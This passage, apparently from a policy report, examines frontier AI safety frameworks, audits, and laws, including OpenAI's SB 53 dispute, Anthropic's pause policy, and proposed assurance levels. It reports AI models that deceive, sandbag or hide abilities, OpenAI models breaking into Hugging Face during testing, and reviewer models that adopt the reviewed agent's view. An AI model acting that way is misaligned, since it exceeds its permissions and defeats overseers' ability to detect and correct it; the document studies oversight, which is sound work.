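The Midas Project complained that one set of safeguards was missing: those against misalignment, which are meant to catch a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. A California law in force since January requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own commitments.

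OpenAI denied both charges, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company said it needed the extra safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for extended periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. These criticisms did not come from Brundage.

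OpenAI has some support on the wording from an unlikely source. AI Lab Watch had already noted in its review of the new framework that the text was unclear and that the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, so OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity to excuse a launch. But OpenAI had ten months to fix the text. When the question mattered, it decided both what its own rule meant and whether its model met the condition.

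California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

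Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had turned away from safety and toward competitiveness and economic growth. Third, no single company might be able to provide some of the safeguards for later models, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers. Anthropic added in the policy itself that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

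Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that the old rule had also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Karnofsky did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But a company that must stop when its own test gives a certain result has a reason to explain the result away. That is a good argument for flexible frameworks and an equally good one for having someone else judge the test.

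Precise rules can also make safety work worse. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required a full round of evaluations every three months. The company once finished three days late and said the extra time had produced better tests. It later extended the interval to six months, partly to avoid rushing. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Gallagher also cites, similarly thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards in legislation. A company can still change its methods and publish what it did and why, so neither point is a reason for secrecy.

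Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments in February. In Anthropic's defense, it had always described the policy as a living document, and it announced the change openly. But if a company can withdraw a promise once keeping it looks too burdensome, its rivals have little reason to rely on that promise when they decide how careful to be.

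The new policy keeps a conditional promise to delay. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. It may end the delay earlier if it stops believing it has a significant lead. Outsiders would struggle to check whether Anthropic is keeping this promise, because they would need to know what it knows about competitors' unreleased models and whether it still believes it is ahead.

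Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promise applies. It hopes developers will invest in "legible demonstrations" that they put safety first, which could help them avoid an accidental race to the bottom. Brundage had made much the same argument in 2024.

### The November 2026 delay

On November 30, nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quoted Amodei calling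 six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The delay is evidence that a company can hold back a model without a binding rule, even under heavy competition. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading only 11 days earlier, rose on the news. The rise is weak evidence of how many customers Anthropic will lose because of the delay, or whether rivals will use the time to catch up.

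To check the delay, outsiders would need to know when Anthropic had originally planned to start training, what standard of security and alignment it was waiting to meet, and whether it had met that standard by the time training began. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had raised a similar concern after the temporary halts that summer. Nolan reported that Adler wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable rather than improvised.

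In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". But he asked for laws to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would be similar to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, but would also bind its competitors.

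## Law, audits or market pressure: who should check the companies

Brundage outlined how legal penalties, market pressure and outside checks could work together in his June 2025 post, more than a year before Amodei asked for laws that would bind every company. He argued that governing frontier AI requires standards that define what counts as safe and secure enough, incentives for companies to meet them, and evidence that they have done so.

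### Standards, incentives and evidence

Brundage cites limits on contaminants in food and the tests that aircraft must pass as examples of standards. He wants AI standards to be precise where companies need predictable rules and flexible elsewhere, with experts updating them as the technology changes.

Brundage would prefer a federal law that fines companies for violating a specific set of standards and encourages them to report mistakes honestly. He favors this over a patchwork of state laws or relying too much on the EU to set rules for American companies. He also wants private pressure. Insurers could charge safer companies less, government departments and businesses could refuse to buy from companies that fell short, and investors could check a developer's practices before funding it. A company that ignores one kind of pressure may respond to another, and an industry would find it harder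 to capture every body that applies it.

Kahn added that a listed AI company without auditors could face shareholder lawsuits if an accident hurt its share price. Anthropic has been exposed to that risk since its shares began trading in November 2026. But Brundage and his co-authors conceded in *Frontier AI Auditing* that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritize selling to businesses or releasing products at all, which limits the pressure customers can put on them.

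Brundage wants three sources of evidence: information that companies publish for anyone to check, independent assessors who examine what companies can't publish, and protected whistleblowers who can report what the other two miss. If employees can safely report violations and nobody does, outsiders have some reason to think there are no flagrant ones, though they have less reason when the protections are weaker.

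### What an audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues for outside assessment. In an audit as the paper defines it, independent experts use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

Brundage and his co-authors do not think companies could replace audits by publishing more, because some details would help attackers, others are trade secrets, and many mean little to non-experts. Auditors could study the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as financial auditors do.

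Auditors would look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal a large training run that the company never mentioned. Auditors might also test a model without its safeguards, read incident reports and interview staff. They could work on company premises to protect secrets, but the company should not be able to watch their tests, because it could then train its models to pass them. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditors should count that against it.

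Few audits would go this deep at first. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could catch | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
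| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff across several teams | Carelessness; cherry-picked results; policies that staff ignore | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion |
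| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements without checking them. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, and Brundage and his co-authors count that review among the first audits at this level. At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's own tests and confirm that customers get the same model the auditors examined. That check could have settled whether OpenAI's o1 system card described the model OpenAI released. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and would offer "treaty-grade" confidence, enough to support an agreement between the United States and China.

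The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It estimates, with "very high uncertainty," that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible as of January 2026.

These near-term goals fall short of the assurance that Brundage's argument about competition depends on. AAL-1 and AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so an AAL-2 audit could reassure a company that suspects its rival of carelessness, but not one that suspects its rival of lying. According to the paper, even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very skeptical party when the stakes were very high.

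An audit is also worth little if the auditor fears losing the client. The paper cites Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large customers, and calls for progress by the end of 2026 toward payment models that avoid this dependence. It recommends that private auditors do the work, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and because one institution should not hold too much power over AI. A separate body with government backing would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

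### Checking a company against its own framework

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), which Brundage co-wrote with 13 others, proposed a narrower check. An outside reviewer would determine whether a company complies with its safety framework, but not whether the framework is adequate. In the dispute over xAI's honesty threshold, for example, a compliance reviewer would ask whether the rule covered Grok Code Fast 1. The reviewer would not judge whether a model that lies 49 percent of the time is safe to release, because that is a question about adequacy.

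The paper describes reviews at three levels of ambition. In the least ambitious, a large accounting firm reads public documents and organization charts at a time the company chooses, and the company announces only that a review took place. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from this, since a company that failed could make the same announcement as one that passed. In the most ambitious, accountants and technical experts examine documents, staff practices and computer systems every year. The company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

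Reviewers can create risks of their own. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. But employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers. By May 2025, Anthropic and the technology company G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

### AVERI's role and interests

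AVERI works on audit standards but doesn't conduct audits. "We're a think tank," Brundage told Kahn. When it launched in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to cover 14 staff and two years of work.

AVERI has no audit fees to protect, but some of its backers could gain from its success. One donor, the AI Underwriting Company, insures AI risks and writes standards. Brundage said the company valued audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. Two of the company's employees co-authored the auditing paper, as did staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing firm UL Solutions, all of which could win auditing work. AVERI has also taken donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not from executives. Brundage called these donors people who "know where the bodies are buried." They may own shares whose value an audit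 could affect.

These interests differ. An insurer benefits from knowing the true risk, while an employee with shares may prefer a reassuring audit result. The interests matter most when AVERI helps decide how demanding an audit must be or who is qualified to do one.

### Dean Ball's private alternative

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that government authorize several private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would be protected from tort liability (civil lawsuits over harm) when customers misused its models.

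The best argument for this plan is that nobody yet knows which rules work. A single regulator would have to pick one approach and might change it too slowly, while competing bodies could try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Because joining is voluntary, each body would also have to offer developers something better than the status quo.

Ball and Brundage both want oversight of companies as well as models, and both want private experts to do much of the checking under public supervision. Ball thanked Brundage in his proposal and later co-authored the auditing paper. They differ mainly over incentives. Brundage prefers fines, which would apply even to companies that never volunteered. A careless company could decline Ball's offer and accept the risk of being sued. Certifiers competing for clients might also become lenient, although Ball's proposal includes safeguards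 against this.

In the auditing paper, Brundage and his co-authors warn that giving companies a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest when a user knowingly misuses a model in a way that even the best precautions could not have prevented. Ball's shield also covers misuse by users, so they and Ball now disagree largely about how much care a company must show to qualify for it.

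Brundage and Ball had already agreed on some policies in November 2024, when they commented on the first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *On the EU AI Code of Practice* supported published safety frameworks, clear transparency rules and protection for employees who report concerns to the government. They wanted to limit "systemic risks" to dangers that developers can measure before release, because no company could test in advance for harm to "society as a whole." The dangers they listed were cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and manipulation.

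Brundage and Ball also suggested dropping a separate series of safety reports and having companies update their frameworks instead. This is a little awkward for Brundage, who later complained that o3-pro had no system card. But they supported other rules in the draft that required technical information about each model.

### The burden on small companies

Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in startups, Perault argues in *AI Model Facts* against broad disclosure laws. If a law punishes inaccurate disclosures, every company must pay people to check them. A large company may have thousands of lawyers, while a startup may have none, and rules that differ among 50 states multiply the work. A law meant to restrain the biggest companies could therefore protect them from competition.

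This is a good argument for exempting small developers, and Brundage and Ball raised a similar concern about the EU draft's rules on training data. It is a weaker argument against audits that cover only frontier developers. The auditing paper covers developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and few startups build such systems. A $500,000 bill would burden those startups far more than OpenAI, and Homewood and colleagues accept that reviews may cost smaller companies too much.

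Perault also argues that some disclosure duties violate the First Amendment. In two cases, a federal appeals court ruled against California laws that made technology companies assess risks to children or report how they moderated content. A law that makes developers predict dangers could fail for the same reason. A law that requires companies to state which tests they ran and when would probably be easier to defend, because such statements are more factual.

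Perault would require only a short fact sheet, with details such as release date, supported languages and standard benchmark scores. The sheet would help customers choose a product, but they would not learn from it how the developer decided the product was safe to release.

### Whether audits would change what companies do

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta, doubts that testing is enough. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools." She points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Brundage and his co-authors also say audits need meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply. Her objection therefore applies most strongly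 to plans that add auditors but don't penalize companies or require them to fix the problems auditors find.

Bogen also co-wrote a September 2026 paper warning that industry proposals focus on catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights. That criticism partly applies to Brundage, because the list of systemic risks he and Ball recommended to the EU left out large-scale discrimination.

Other critics doubt that evaluators can stay independent when the company sets the terms. In September 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on the legal website Just Security, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

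Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks evaluators who have desks at the company and go to its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticize people who have become their friends. But he also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. On this view, auditors need to spend time with the same staff who could compromise their independence. Anthropic would also keep the right to redact sensitive or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable.

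### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during safety testing. METR then investigated independently. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their raw reasoning, and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process.

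METR's small team could not read all this, so it handed much of the reading to AI agents. Using the models for this analysis cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. That is within the auditing paper's estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, though it covered only one incident and excluded staff pay. METR also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise its usage limit, which went from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. A less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation by refusing.

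METR warned that its AI agents may have made errors it had not caught. One of the models it used, OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR added that its methods would not have protected against deception by the reviewing agents.

Hall and Thompson tested AI reviewers on transcripts that people had already labeled. When they allowed a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the best reviewers caught nearly all cheating on tasks and around 80 percent of sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities. If an auditor had 10,000 transcripts and 100 contained sandbagging, such a reviewer would find 80, miss 20 and wrongly flag 495 others, so people would have to check 575 transcripts to confirm the 80. This accuracy may be enough to estimate how common a problem is, but not to rule out one disastrous case.

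Many outside testers get far less access than METR did. Some told Axios that they had days instead of weeks to test before a release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Researchers often share a single connection with a usage cap. The auditing paper recommends permissive usage limits even at its lowest level.

### What current laws and bills require

California's SB 53, which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking, relies mainly on disclosure. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, large developers must publish their safety frameworks and the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. ARI objects that the law has no adequate way to verify what developers say.

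Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is roughly the auditing paper's estimate of the cost of one AAL-2 audit. They also dropped public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models, so the state receives confidential summaries instead. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) presents the law as a first step that produces evidence for later policy, and says California will need to strengthen outside assessment.

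Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is similar to laws in California and New York, but adds third-party audits, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) identifies as its most notable addition. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to ISACo's *Bills Approved by Both Chambers* (2026).

In its *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026), the technology trade group NetChoice called the audit requirement impossible to meet. It objected that the law neither defines an audit method nor provides a way to certify auditors. The objection has merit, since Brundage and his co-authors also found no accepted criteria detailed enough for these audits. They warned that demanding the impossible encourages corner-cutting. But auditors may not invest in better methods until companies have to hire them.

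The 2025 version of California's SB 813 resembled Ball's plan. The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. In 2026 the legislature passed a much-changed version, amended on August 24. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* reports that the state would set qualifications for independent verifiers. Developers would not have to use one, as the software trade group BSA noted with approval. Illinois, by contrast, would require audits but not say who is qualified to do them.

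The EU's code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Kahn reports that developers of models with systemic risks must give outside evaluators free access for testing, but that the Act doesn't explicitly require audits of the companies' own evaluations. According to the auditing paper, the code fully covers misuse and unintended behavior by AI systems, while the California and New York laws cover them only in part.

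The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress that OpenAI supports, would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also calls for annual independent audits and for government testing of the most capable models before release. The government could recommend changes but not block a model, and a company could release the model if the testers missed their deadline. The proposed federal rules would replace state laws on the same risks. In his 2025 post, Brundage also prefers federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but he focuses on fines for violating specific standards.

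*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments start by requiring audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defense. It says a wider mandate could help if market pressure proves too weak, but it does not endorse a particular one. It also observes that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and generally require only that a company have some policy. An auditor enforcing such a law would mostly check whether the company followed its own rules.
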